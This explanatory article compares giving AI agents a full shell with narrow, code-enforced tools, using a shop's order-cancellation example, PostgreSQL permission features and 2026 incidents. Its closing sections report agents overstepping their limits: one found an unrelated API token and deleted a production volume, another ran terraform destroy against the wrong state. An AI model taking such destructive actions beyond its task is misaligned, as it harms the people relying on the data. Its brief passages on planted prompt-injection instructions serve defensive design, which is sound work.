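# Narrow tools or a full shell: how much power to give an AI agent over each operation

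## What is the difference between a shell and a narrow tool?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as editing files, querying a database, sending an email, or canceling an order. The model itself produces only text, and the software determines what that text can do, so developers have to decide how much power to give the agent over each operation. They can give it a shell, a program that runs any text command the model writes, with all the rights of the account it runs under. Or they can write narrow tools, functions that each perform one operation, with fixed parameters and limits that code outside the model enforces. The choice affects how much harm a mistaken or manipulated agent can do and how much of its work it can finish.

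### The agent loop

Nearly all agents run the same loop. The harness, the software around the model, sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it takes. The model answers with a tool call, a short text that names a tool and fills in its parameters. The harness runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which writes another call or a final answer.

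A model can reach a disk, a database or any other system only through the tools its harness offers. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, calls the set of things an agent can do its action space, and gives the example of ChatGPT and Google Drive. ChatGPT can access a user's Drive only if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool plus the Google login, or a code execution tool plus access tokens. The Drive tool gives access only to the Drive, while the browser and code execution tools also give access to much else.

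The loop also carries text back to the model. A web page, an email or a customer's note on an order arrives in the same stream as the user's instructions. In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants an instruction in that text, and the model may follow it. Anyone choosing tools for an agent therefore has to consider both the calls the model might write by mistake and those a stranger might get it to write.

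### Cancelling order 1042

Suppose a shop runs a support agent, and a customer wants to cancel order 1042. With a shell, the model might write this:

```
psql "$SHOP_DB" -c "UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = 1042"
```

Here `psql` is a standard command-line program for working with a database, and `$SHOP_DB` stands for the database's address and password, which are already stored on the machine. The command works, but the shell isn't limited to handling orders. It would also run a line that deletes a directory, installs a program or sends the password to an outside server.

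With raw SQL access, a database connection on which the agent may run any statement its database account allows, the model writes only the inner part:

```
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = 1042;
```

An ordinary database account gives the model much less access than a shell, because it can't reach the rest of the machine. The orders are no safer, though. If the model leaves out the `WHERE` clause when cancelling an order, it cancels every order in the table, and if the account has the rights, a `DELETE` or a `DROP TABLE` will also run.

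The narrow version looks like this:

```
cancel_order(order_id=1042)
```

The tool runs ordinary code that a developer wrote in advance. The code might look up the order, check that it belongs to the customer in the current conversation and has not shipped, and then run the same `UPDATE` statement with the number filled in. The database receives the same SQL in all three cases, but in the last one the developer chose everything except the number, which the model chose.

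The model can still get the number wrong and try to cancel 1024. The ownership check can stop it from cancelling another customer's order, but only if the customer's identity comes from the login session and not from the model. If the tool had a second parameter, `customer_id`, that the model filled in, a persuasive stranger could get the model to enter someone else's ID.

### From a full shell to a single operation

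Several arrangements fall between the shell and `cancel_order`, and most real systems use at least one of them. They differ in granularity, meaning how much a single tool can do.

| Interface | What the model writes | What sets the limit | What it means for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shell | Any command | The rights of the operating-system account | Anything the account can do on the machine or over the network |
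| Shell in a sandbox | Any command | Walls around the program that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces | Free action inside the walls; orders are at risk only if the database is reachable from there |
| Raw SQL access | Any statement | The rights of the database account | Any change to any table the account may write to |
| Generic API tool | Any request to one service | The rights of the access key | Cancellations, but also refunds or price changes if the service offers them |
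| Read-only query tool | Any query that reads | An account or server that rejects writes | No cancellations at all; possibly every customer's address |
| Single-operation tool | Values for fixed parameters | The tool's own code | One cancellation per call, subject to the checks |

The rows are only roughly in order. A read-only query tool can't change any records but may expose the whole customer table, while `cancel_order` changes records and reveals almost nothing. Stein sorts tools by whether they perceive, reason or act, and by whether they work in a constrained environment (narrow tools) or an open one (general tools). A tool that searches Ticketmaster for tickets is narrow and only perceives, while one that operates a computer through mouse clicks is general and acts. Stein rates general-purpose action tools as the largest expansion of what an agent can do, and narrow action tools as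 a smaller one.

A tool with a narrow scope can still have large consequences. One of Stein's examples of a narrow action tool sends cryptocurrency. Stein also uses "narrow" more loosely than it is used here, to mean that the environment is constrained, for instance to one particular API. A tool that accepted every request that API offers could count as narrow by that definition, but it would still be a generic tool, meaning one with a formal signature that accepts open-ended content.

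The account behind a tool matters as much as the tool. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) list of security risks for language-model applications, describes a tool that is meant only to read data but logs in to the database under an account that can also insert, update and delete. A developer can restrict the tool's interface or the account's permissions without changing the other. If the shop gave its agent raw SQL access under an account that could only update the status column of the orders table, the agent could not delete anything or change a price. It could still cancel every order in one statement, because permission to update a column does not by itself limit how many rows a statement changes.

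### Structured is not the same as narrow

Much of the confusion on this subject comes from MCP, the Model Context Protocol. MCP is an open standard for offering tools to an agent through a server, a small program that sits between the agent and another system. The server publishes a schema for each tool that gives its name, purpose and parameter types, so software can reject a call that passes a word as an order number. MCP dates from late 2024, and Stein describes it as the predominant standard for agent tools.

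MCP calls look more orderly than shell commands, but the protocol only sets their format. It doesn't determine how much power the agent has, though people often argue about "MCP or the shell" as if it did. A schema can require a parameter called `sql` to be a string, but a statement that reads one customer's record and one that drops the table are both strings, so a tool that accepts either is still generic even though its calls are structured.

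*MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, a Microsoft paper (Malik, Talasu and colleagues, 2026), compares the two approaches on 14 dimensions. It rates the shell's blast radius, or worst-case damage, as unlimited and MCP's as limited to the capabilities the server exposes. These ratings are true but not very informative for a developer, because a server can expose a tool that runs any SQL, and an agent can then do any damage SQL allows.

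In Malik and colleagues' database example, the limits come from how the developer builds the tool, not from MCP itself. On the shell side, a `psql` command logs in with an administrator's credentials and retrieves all customers in the EU. On the MCP side, the agent calls a tool named `query_database` with two parameters, a string of SQL and a read-only flag set to true. Malik and colleagues credit the MCP version with rejecting writes, blocking changes to the table structure, keeping the credentials away from the model and limiting the rate of queries. These protections are real, but a developer has to write or configure each one, and a tool with none of them would still be a valid MCP tool. The read-only flag looks especially fragile because it is a parameter of the call, so the model can turn the limit off unless the server refuses the value "false".

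The paper's assumptions widen the gap further. Malik and colleagues use "CLI" to mean unrestricted execution on the host system and "MCP" to mean a properly configured server with appropriate tools. So they compare a shell with no precautions to an MCP server with many, and some of the advantage they find comes from the precautions. They do list overly broad tool scopes among MCP's risks, which implies that the protocol alone doesn't make a tool narrow. Stein's catalogue supports this. The ticket search, the cryptocurrency transfer and the mouse-click tool all come as MCP servers, and the general-purpose kind has driven much of the recent growth in agents' use of action tools.

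A harness can also be very narrow without a schema, for example if it accepts only the word "cancel" followed by a number and discards every other line.

Structure is still useful. A server that holds the database password can keep it hidden from the model, and a typed parameter gives the developer something definite to check. Someone still has to write the limits, but a rule about an order number is much easier to write than one about an arbitrary command.

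### Least privilege

The rule behind narrow tools is that every program should get the least privilege necessary to do its job. Saltzer (1973) wrote it down in a two-page working note, *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, and credited it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Multics was an operating system that many people used at once, and Saltzer wanted to make it possible to certify that the system was secure.

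In one of his examples, a program in the language PL/I could reach only the variables it declared, unless it used pointers. With pointers, a program in the most privileged part of Multics could reach any data there. To certify one component, an auditor would then have to read every privileged program that used pointers and confirm that none of them could interfere with it. An auditor of the shop's agent faces the same problem if the agent has a shell, because any command might change an order. If `cancel_order` is the only tool that changes orders, the auditor can read just that function.

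*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes least privilege among its eight design principles, mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. The paper also describes protected subsystems, which resemble narrow tools more closely than the general principle does. A protected subsystem bundles data with procedures. Outside programs cannot touch the data and can call the procedures only at designated entry points. A file's owner could use one to let others learn the average of the figures in the file without seeing any single figure. Ordinary file permissions cannot express that restriction because they control only reading and writing. `cancel_order` is such an entry point. It lets the agent change an order's status in one way, under stated conditions, without giving it a general right to write to the table.

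OWASP applies the rule to agents under the heading "excessive agency", a vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damage, whatever caused that output. It traces the vulnerability to tools with needless functions, accounts with needless rights, and high-impact actions that go ahead without independent approval. It advises developers to avoid open-ended extensions "where possible", such as those that run a shell command or fetch a URL, and to use more granular ones. For example, a developer whose application has to write output to a file could let it run a shell command, but then it could run any other command too. OWASP recommends an extension that only writes files.

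The advice has been stable. OWASP's *LLM08*, the corresponding entry in an earlier edition, gave the same advice in nearly the same words. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app developers, also recommends a tool that reads one type of user setting over one that executes any shell command. OWASP (2026) issued a new edition in August 2026. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security firm Citadelo, reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third while the recommended remedies changed little.

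That climb doesn't prove that narrow tools work. According to Citadelo, incident data made up only 25% of the weight in the new ranking, and the community's vote counted for more. The category also covers over-privileged accounts and missing approvals, so its rank cannot show how much harm came from open-ended tools. OWASP's case for granular tools, that fewer possible commands mean fewer possible disasters, is a plausible argument rather than a measurement.

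The argument for a shell is equally plausible. *Two tools to rule them all*, an essay on agent software, points out that with predefined tools a developer must anticipate and build every capability. A `send_email` function that takes only a recipient, a subject and a body can't attach a file, and after the developer adds attachments, somebody will want to copy in a colleague. The shop would soon have the same problem, for example when a customer wants to drop one item from order 1042 and keep the rest. `cancel_order` can't do that, but an agent with a shell could probably work out a way.

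Saltzer reported in 1973 that he had found no case in which least privilege seriously conflicted with what a system was for, and he attributed most violations to "short-term programming convenience". But he was writing about operating system components, whose designers knew in advance what each one had to do. The least privilege a job needs is well defined only if someone can say what the job is, and people value agents largely because they can take on requests that nobody specified in advance. Only evidence from agents can settle how far Saltzer's finding applies to them. The two claims to test are that narrow tools reduce the damage agents do and that narrow tools reduce what agents can do for their users.

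## How does a narrow tool limit damage, and when does the limit fail?

Worst-case damage is the largest loss an agent could cause with the operations open to it within a given number of calls. It is a suitable measure of whether narrow tools reduce damage because it stays the same whether the model behaves well or badly. A narrow tool lowers this maximum but doesn't make the model any less likely to err.

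### Worst-case damage

Take a set of tools T and a limit of n calls. A sequence of calls is permitted if the software around the model would carry out every call in it, and L is the loss the owner has suffered by the end of the sequence. The worst-case damage is then:

```
D(T, n) = max L(c1, c2, ..., ck)    over all permitted sequences with k ≤ n
```

The definition covers sequences of calls because the harm from one call can depend on earlier ones. Deleting a backup does little harm while the original exists, but a great deal if the agent has already deleted the original. The owner also has to decide what L counts. For a read-only query tool, L is zero if it counts altered records, but it may include the whole customer table if it counts disclosed ones.

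The formula for D doesn't include probabilities. A model that picks the wrong order number in one cancellation out of 500 will presumably do so about as often through `cancel_order` as through SQL. That rate affects the expected loss, which weights each sequence by how likely the model is to write it, but not the maximum. Because the maximum covers the sequence an attacker would choose, it applies to a model under prompt injection as well as to one that makes ordinary mistakes. The drawback is that D doesn't measure how likely the worst case is.

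*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) uses a cruder measure. It proposes software that hides risky tools from an agent until it needs them. The tools an agent can see are scored by adding 0 points for each low-risk tool, 1 for each medium-risk tool and 4 for each high-risk tool. The score is easy to compute because nobody has to estimate possible losses in money. But a tool that can transfer at most five euros and one that can transfer five million both get a 4, because both transfer value.

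Their threat model assumes that the list of tools the model sees is the complete list it can call, so it can't reach a hidden tool by writing its name or sending a malformed call. The definition of D needs the same assumption. If a harness leaves a tool off the list but would still run it, the tool counts as permitted, and hiding it doesn't lower D.

### The shop's worst case

The figures in this example are illustrative. The shop has 400,000 orders on file, averaging 80 euros each. With raw SQL access, one faulty statement can alter the records of all these orders, which total 32 million euros. The shop wouldn't necessarily lose that much, because most of the goods have presumably shipped and last night's backup may still hold the correct statuses. But until someone restores them, the shop can't tell which orders to pack, refund or chase for payment.

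Now replace the connection with a `cancel_order` tool that cancels only unpaid orders, at most 50 a day, and keeps each one restorable for 30 days. In outline, its code does this:

```
cancel_order(order_id):
    customer = the customer logged in to this session
    lock the daily counter
    if today's count is 50 or more:        reject
    order = look up order_id
    if order.customer is not customer:     reject
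    if order.status is not "unpaid":       reject
    copy the order to the 30-day archive
    set order.status to "cancelled"
    add 1 to the counter and release the lock
```

Across all its conversations, the agent can now affect 50 orders a day. At the average price, that comes to 4,000 euros, one eight-thousandth of the SQL figure, but the worst case is higher. If the 50 largest unpaid orders were worth 2,000 euros each, the agent could affect 100,000 euros in a day. To keep the maximum at 4,000 euros, the code has to limit the total value per day as well as the number of orders.

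The ceiling also depends partly on a person or monitoring program checking the cancellations at least once a month, because the shop can restore an order only within 30 days. An agent that wrongly cancelled 50 orders a day would cancel 1,500 in the first 30 days, worth 120,000 euros at the average price. The shop could restore all of them if somebody noticed in time. After that, another 4,000 euros of cancellations would become permanent each day.

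### What a tool can restrict

The `cancel_order` tool restricts the operation, which orders it can change, how many it can change, how permanent the change is, and the conditions for making it. Code outside the model enforces all five restrictions. An instruction in the prompt can make a bad call less likely, but the harness will still run the call if the model writes it, so the instruction doesn't reduce the damage the call can do.

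The simplest limit is on the operation itself. The tool's code contains one statement that changes one column, and the permissions of its database account can also enforce that limit. If the developer gave the agent raw SQL access and told it never to delete anything, a `DELETE` would still run if the agent issued one. Iyer and Babu give the example of an email agent that only has to summarize a message but can also see tools for sending, forwarding and deleting mail. If the message contains a planted instruction, the only defense left is for the model to refuse it.

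The ownership check limits the tool to orders that belong to the customer identified by the login session. A model that is instead told to "touch only this customer's orders" can identify the customer only from text in the conversation, which the customer may have written.

Limiting quantity requires both a single `order_id` parameter, which caps each call at one order, and the counter, which caps the daily total. The counter must be stored where the agent can't change it, and it must cover all conversations together. If each of 200 conversations had its own allowance of 50, the daily maximum would be 10,000 orders, or 800,000 euros. A model can't keep this count because it can't see the other conversations. A harness can count shell commands as easily as tool calls, although Malik and colleagues say that a shell doesn't support rate limits. But a cap on commands would do little to limit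 damage when one command can change 400,000 orders.

Changes are reversible because the code makes an archive copy before it changes anything. The agent must not have permission to alter or empty the archive. If a prompt tells the agent to make the backup instead, the backup depends on the same model that makes the changes, working under an account that can probably delete it. An archive can't undo a sent email, a payment to an outside account or the disclosure of an address to a stranger. For these, the developer has to rely on the other four restrictions.

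The last restriction is the precondition, here that the order is unpaid. The code reads the status from the database rather than relying on the model for it. Iyer and Babu build their whole method on such checks. For each risky tool, they list the facts that the software must have on record before the agent can see the tool. In their main example, `send_email` stays hidden until the software has recorded that the recipient is confirmed.

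Who may record such a fact matters most. Iyer and Babu allow it to be recorded by a user's explicit confirmation or a check of verified metadata, but not by any tool that copies or summarizes outside text. On their benchmark, with seven commercially hosted or open models, this rule eliminated the high-risk calls that the planted instructions were meant to trigger. When they let the planted text forge the confirmation, the defense failed. The success is nearly true by definition, since an agent can't call a tool that the harness won't run. The failure is more useful to a developer. If the shop's `cancel_order` tool had a `customer_confirmed` parameter that the model filled in, planted text could forge that confirmation too.

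Iyer and Babu contrast hiding a tool from the model with guardrails that check a call after the model has written it. If fixed code does the checking, the worst-case damage is the same either way, because a rejected call changes nothing.

### The SQL ladder

Databases already have features that restrict access more than raw SQL does but less than `cancel_order` does. PostgreSQL, the open-source database that `psql` connects to, is a good example because its manual documents what each feature does not prevent. The table adds another illustrative figure, that 5,000 of the shop's orders are unpaid at any time.

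| Level of access | Most orders the agent could change | What else it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Full account | All 400,000, worth 32 million euros | Deleting tables, changing other accounts' rights |
| Restricted role that may update order statuses | All 400,000 | Reading any table it has rights to |
| Read-only role | None | Disclosing every row it can read, overloading the server |
| Row-level rule (unpaid to cancelled only) | All 5,000 unpaid orders in one statement, worth 400,000 euros | Reading the rows the rules leave visible |
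| Parameterized query for one order | One per call, about 80 euros, with no daily limit | Choosing any order number |
| Stored procedure with all the checks | 50 a day, about 4,000 euros | Whatever a bug in the procedure allows |

A full account, which PostgreSQL calls a superuser, can run any statement on any table. PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* describes ready-made sets of rights that an administrator can grant to lesser accounts. One set, `pg_execute_server_program`, lets its holder run programs on the database server, and PostgreSQL's developers warn that a holder could use it to gain superuser-level access. An agent with raw SQL access under such an account has something close to a shell on the database machine.

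An administrator can grant a restricted role rights to specific tables or even specific columns. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* uses a table modeled on a Unix password file as an example. Ordinary users can read names and phone numbers but not stored passwords, and they can update a phone number but not a user name. Unless the table also has row-level rules, an account can use its rights on every row, so column rights alone would still let an agent cancel all 400,000 orders.

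A developer can make a PostgreSQL connection read-only by using an account without write rights or, less securely, by setting the session to read-only mode. This mode rejects inserts, updates, deletions, changes to table structure and grants of rights. But according to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, the session setting is only a default, which a later statement can override for a single transaction. The mode also doesn't prevent all writes to disk. It catches careless statements, but an agent that can run any SQL needs an account without write rights.

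Neither version prevents disclosure. The predefined role `pg_read_all_data` can read every table, which for the shop might include every customer's name and address. Under either version, the agent can also slow the server down for everybody else. If the model joined the orders table to itself without specifying which rows to match, the query would generate 160 billion pairs of orders. Some of PostgreSQL's monitoring functions, which another predefined role may run, can also hold locks on tables for a long time. A time limit on each statement and a separate copy of the database for queries would contain most of these slowdowns. To limit disclosure, the developer has to restrict the rows and columns the account can read.

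Database views are one way to limit damage. A view is a stored query that users can treat as a table, and its owner can grant rights to the view without granting the same rights to the tables behind it. In an example from 2ndQuadrant's copy of the PostgreSQL manual, users may change a view of a shoelace inventory, and each change adds an entry to a log that they can read but can't forge or erase. An agent's audit trail could work the same way. But using a view can also trigger its rules, and PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* notes that these can write to other tables. A view that has to hide rows also needs the `security_barrier` attribute. Without it, PostgreSQL may run functions from the user's query before it applies the view's filter, and those functions can expose hidden values.

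Row-level rules test each row before a statement can read or change it. For the shop, two rules might look like this:

```
CREATE POLICY agent_reads ON orders FOR SELECT TO support_agent
    USING (true);
CREATE POLICY agent_cancels ON orders FOR UPDATE TO support_agent
    USING (status = 'unpaid')
    WITH CHECK (status = 'cancelled');
```

The agent can read every order, but it can update an order only if its status is "unpaid" before the update (`USING`) and "cancelled" after it (`WITH CHECK`). If the account is also restricted to updating the status column, the database enforces both the operation and the precondition, even though the model still writes its own SQL. An `UPDATE` without a `WHERE` clause would cancel the 5,000 unpaid orders instead of all 400,000.

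Quantity is harder to limit this way, because the database applies the rule to one row at a time. A rule can read another table, such as a count of the day's cancellations, but the manual shows how a rule that does this can fail. In its example, an administrator lowers a user's clearance and then edits a record while the user's query is running. The user sees the new text because the rule checked her old clearance.

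Identifying the customer is also difficult. The manual's examples compare the row's owner with the current database account, but a support agent normally serves all customers through one account. The rule must then get the customer's identity from somewhere else that the agent's SQL can't write to.

Superusers always bypass the rules, and a table's owner normally does too. The rules also don't cover `TRUNCATE`, the command that empties a whole table. The PostgreSQL 10 manual lists all three exemptions, and Crunchy Data's *Row Security Policies*, a copy of the version 17 manual, still lists the first two. The rules may therefore not restrict an agent that connects as the owner of the orders table, even if they worked when the developer tested them from another account.

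With a parameterized query, the developer writes the statement and the model supplies only values:

```
PREPARE cancel (int) AS
    UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = $1;
```

PostgreSQL parses the statement before it receives the value, so a value can't turn into a new command. But PostgreSQL's *PREPARE* presents the feature mainly as a way to save processing time, and the fixed statement can be a `DELETE`. It can also affect many rows. If the condition were `WHERE placed_on < $1`, a single date could cancel every order in the shop's history. `PREPARE` also takes no rights away from the account, so the restriction exists only if the tool's code sends this statement and no other.

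A stored procedure moves all of `cancel_order` into the database. PostgreSQL can run a function with its owner's rights instead of the caller's. The agent's account then needs only the right to call that function and no rights to the orders table, so someone who stole the agent's password could only call the function. This is very close to the protected subsystem that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975.

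PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION* notes that every account may call a new function unless the function's author revokes that right. An account that its administrator considers read-only may therefore be able to change data by calling a function someone else wrote. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* warns that users who can define functions can get others to unintentionally run their code, and it recommends tight control over who may define them. An agent's account shouldn't have the right to define functions.

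### A general tool beside the narrow ones

Adding a tool to a set can't lower D, because every sequence that was possible before is still possible. A set of tools is therefore at least as dangerous as its most dangerous member. Suppose the shop's developers add a `run_sql` tool so that the agent can answer questions about sales, and its account can write to the orders table. The worst case is 32 million euros again, and the limit of 50 a day no longer protects the shop, although `cancel_order` works as before. Similarly, switching off a coding agent's file-writing tool doesn't stop it from writing files if it still has a shell. A limit can also fail without any new tool, if the agent can read a file that contains a password for a more powerful account.

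The remedy is to remove the general tool or give it separate, more limited permissions. To answer the sales questions, an agent needs only a read-only account on a copy of the database that omits customers' names. Malik and colleagues recommend using a shell for local development work and MCP for anything that crosses a trust boundary. This reduces the worst-case damage only if the shell can't reach anything across that boundary.

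### Harmless tools that combine

Two tools can do more damage together than the sum of what each could do alone. A coding agent might have one tool that writes files inside a project folder and another that takes no parameters and runs the project's tests. Neither tool looks like a shell. Writing a file does nothing until some program uses it, and running the existing tests is routine. But tests are programs, so an agent that can write them and then run them can execute any code with the rights of the test runner.

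A developer who reviews tools one by one will miss this. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their per-tool risk levels don't capture it. Showing the agent only the tools it needs at each step wouldn't necessarily help, because the file stays on the disk after the tool that wrote it is removed from the list.

Checking every combination of tools is slow, since twenty tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It is faster to look for tools that execute what another tool wrote, and for tools that send out what another tool read, such as an email function alongside a customer lookup. The developer can then restrict the tool that executes or sends. The tests can run in a sandbox without passwords or network access, and the email function can send only to the customer in the current session. Forbidding the agent to edit test files would be a weaker fix, because the tests also run the program code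 the agent is there to change.

### Small losses that add up

If no call can cost more than d, then n calls can cost up to n times d. A parameterized query that cancels one order per call seems modest, but 400,000 calls would cancel everything, and an agent can work through the night. The daily limit slows this down without ending it. Over a year, 50 wrong cancellations a day come to 18,250 orders, worth 1.46 million euros, and about 1.34 million euros' worth would be too old to restore. (This assumes that enough new unpaid orders keep coming in.)

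A daily limit therefore needs a longer-term limit as well, such as 300 cancellations a month, after which the tool stops working until a person has checked. It also helps to have an alarm that alerts someone to unusual activity even when no single call breaks a rule, such as three days in a row of 50 cancellations when the agent normally makes eight a day. The archive period also has to be comfortably longer than the time the shop takes to notice a problem.

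These limits can also block legitimate work. After a supplier fails, the shop may need to make 600 cancellations in one afternoon, and the tool will reject most of them.

### Tools that are destructive by design

A tool that performs only one operation and takes one well-checked parameter can still do ruinous damage if that operation is destructive. For example, limiting an agent to `delete_database(name)` doesn't protect the databases it can reach, because the permitted operation is the one that destroys them.

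Developers can at least identify such tools in advance. Iyer and Babu put a tool in their highest risk class if its effects are irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfer value, which covers sending email, deleting, sharing files and paying. Two annotators labeled the tools in their benchmark and took the higher label when they disagreed, as they did over a calendar tool that might move a legal deadline. Iyer and Babu argue that too high a label only adds an authorization check, while too low a label can expose a dangerous tool. But an extra check can also block work that somebody needed.

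Their method also steers the agent toward safer routes. It gives each possible route to the goal a score and chooses the lowest:

```
score = number of steps + λ × (sum of the risk points of the tools used)
```

The operator sets λ. At Iyer and Babu's default of 2, a high-risk tool's 4 points count as much as eight extra steps, so the method would choose a search followed by a check over an immediate deletion if both reached the goal. If deletion is the only route, the method still allows it after authorization, and Iyer and Babu acknowledge that they don't prevent misuse after legitimate authorization.

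Changing what the tool does is often a better remedy. `delete_database` can disconnect the database and mark it for deletion, leaving a separate program that the agent can't call to erase it two weeks later. When an action can't be delayed this way, as with a payment, the tool can prepare it and leave the final step to a person. Some destructive tools don't belong in an agent's list at all, because nobody has ever needed the agent to use them.

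### Bugs in the tool

These figures assume that the tool's code is correct. In `cancel_order`, the line that locks the counter is easy to forget. Without it, two conversations could both read a count of 49 and both go ahead, and 200 simultaneous conversations could exceed the limit by much more. The code might also take the customer's identity from the wrong place, or build its SQL by pasting in text from the model, which would turn a narrow tool into a generic one.

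A short function with a single purpose can still be unsafe. The PostgreSQL manual gives the example of a short function that checks a password and runs with its owner's rights. If the developer omits or only partly fills in the setting that controls where PostgreSQL looks for the function's tables, a user can subvert the check. The manual uses the example to show the correct form, so it isn't evidence of how often developers get it wrong.

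Testing helps if the developer tests rejections as well as successes, including attempts to cancel someone else's order, a paid order or a fifty-first order, and two calls made at the same instant. Since some bugs will survive any testing, the account behind the tool should have only the rights the tool needs. Suppose the account behind `cancel_order` can update only the status column, and the row-level rule lets it change that status only from "unpaid" to "cancelled". If the counter fails completely, the agent can cancel the 5,000 orders that are unpaid at that moment, worth 400,000 euros. That is a hundred times the intended daily limit, but one-eightieth of what the same bug could cost under an account that can change any order.

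## Would narrower tools have prevented recent accidents?

In 2026, several developers published accounts of AI agents that wiped their databases or files. Four of these accounts are detailed enough to test the claim that narrow tools reduce damage. In all four, the agent could run shell commands. None involved an attacker, so they concern mistakes rather than prompt injection.

The same four questions apply to each accident. Which operation did the harm? What interface did the agent use to reach it? Would a tool set fitted to the assigned task have included that operation? What useful work would that tool set have ruled out? A fitted tool set means the tools a careful developer would have written for the job before the accident, since anyone can design a tool to block a mistake they already know about.

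### PocketOS and the deleted volume

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers depended on. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, told the story in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a disk at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It looked for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Then it used `curl`, a standard program for sending web requests, to send Railway this instruction:

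```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Nine seconds later the volume was gone, and PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy. Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Press accounts disagree about how the agent came to have this access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says PocketOS used the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it in a test environment. Crane says the agent was working on a staging task. In Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab differs with Crane on some points but agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it found the token on the developer's machine. So the agent had production access that apparently nobody had meant to give it.

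| Point | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Made for adding and removing custom domains, with no warning that it could do more | Had access to the whole account, the broadest kind |
| Available limits on tokens | None by operation, environment or resource | By workspace, project or environment |
| Backups | Stored in the same volume and lost with it | Looked unavailable after the deletion; Railway also keeps offsite copies |
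| The data | Three months missing, about 30 hours after the deletion | All recovered |

The last row is mostly a matter of timing. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery, which came after Crane's post.

Both men seem partly right about the tokens. Crane could have made one limited to a single project, so his complaint that every Railway token is "effectively root" goes too far. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make this choice obvious. But apart from a login system meant for third-party apps, he lists no token limited to one kind of operation, such as changing domains. PocketOS's custom domains presumably belonged to its live service, so a token limited to the live service's project might still have allowed the deletion. A token limited to staging presumably would not have.

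A tool set suited to the staging job already existed. In early 2026 Railway offered an experimental MCP server that excluded destructive actions "by design". The server could deploy services, fetch logs, and read and set environment variables, where programs often keep their passwords. An agent with only these tools could probably have repaired a credential mismatch without being able to delete a volume. A person would have had to wipe the staging database to start afresh or attach a customer's own domain, which seems a minor inconvenience.

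But the server would have protected PocketOS only if it had replaced the shell, and Cursor's agent needs some way to run code. Crane had also given the agent written rules against guessing and against destructive commands nobody had requested, but no code enforced them.

### What Railway changed

Railway responded by changing the delete operation itself. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published a week after the accident, announced that volumes deleted through the API would stay recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting backups too.

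Railway already gave customers those 48 hours to recover a volume if they deleted it in the dashboard rather than through the API. The difference had hurt at least one other customer. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum, a customer asks about a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident. A Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and that the recovery window applies only to deletions made in the dashboard.

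The new 48-hour delay would have spared PocketOS a weekend of disruption, because Crane noticed the loss within minutes. It would help less if the deletion happened as a company closed on Friday afternoon, because the delay would end on Sunday, before staff returned.

Railway's own agent tools now vary in what they can delete. The server that Railway hosts has no tool for deleting volumes, and Anthropic's directory of connectors lists none for it either. But one of the server's tools, `railway-agent`, is generic because it passes plain-language requests to Railway's own AI agent. Another, `accept-deploy`, puts pending changes into effect. Abdelwahab's argument that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the server's tools are predefined is therefore too strong.

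According to Abdelwahab, Railway's agent stages every destructive operation for a user to review, and a database removal is one of the changes that can be staged. An outside agent might therefore ask Railway's agent to stage a removal, then accept it itself using `accept-deploy`. Railway marks `accept-deploy` as destructive so that the user's software will prompt for confirmation, but software that ignores the mark won't.

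The version of the server that runs locally does include a `remove_volume` tool, which returns a preview and then requires the parameter `confirm: true`. If the model can set that parameter itself, the preview may help an agent notice that it has misread the situation, but it won't stop one that has already decided to delete.

### Terraform and the wrong list

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description. A state file lists the resources Terraform manages, and `terraform destroy` removes everything on that list.

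Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform found no record of his existing infrastructure and began to build it all again. He stopped it when he noticed the long list of new resources, but it had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to identify the duplicates and delete only those, using AWS's command-line program.

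Meanwhile Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file, which listed the whole course platform, replaced the current one. The agent then said that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates through AWS. Grigorev thought this was logical and let the agent proceed.

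The command removed the database, the network, the load balancers and the automatic snapshots. The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. AWS staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. That mistake explains the duplicates, but `terraform destroy` became dangerous only after the old state file was back in place. If the file had stayed on the old computer, the same command would presumably have removed the duplicates and left the course platform alone.

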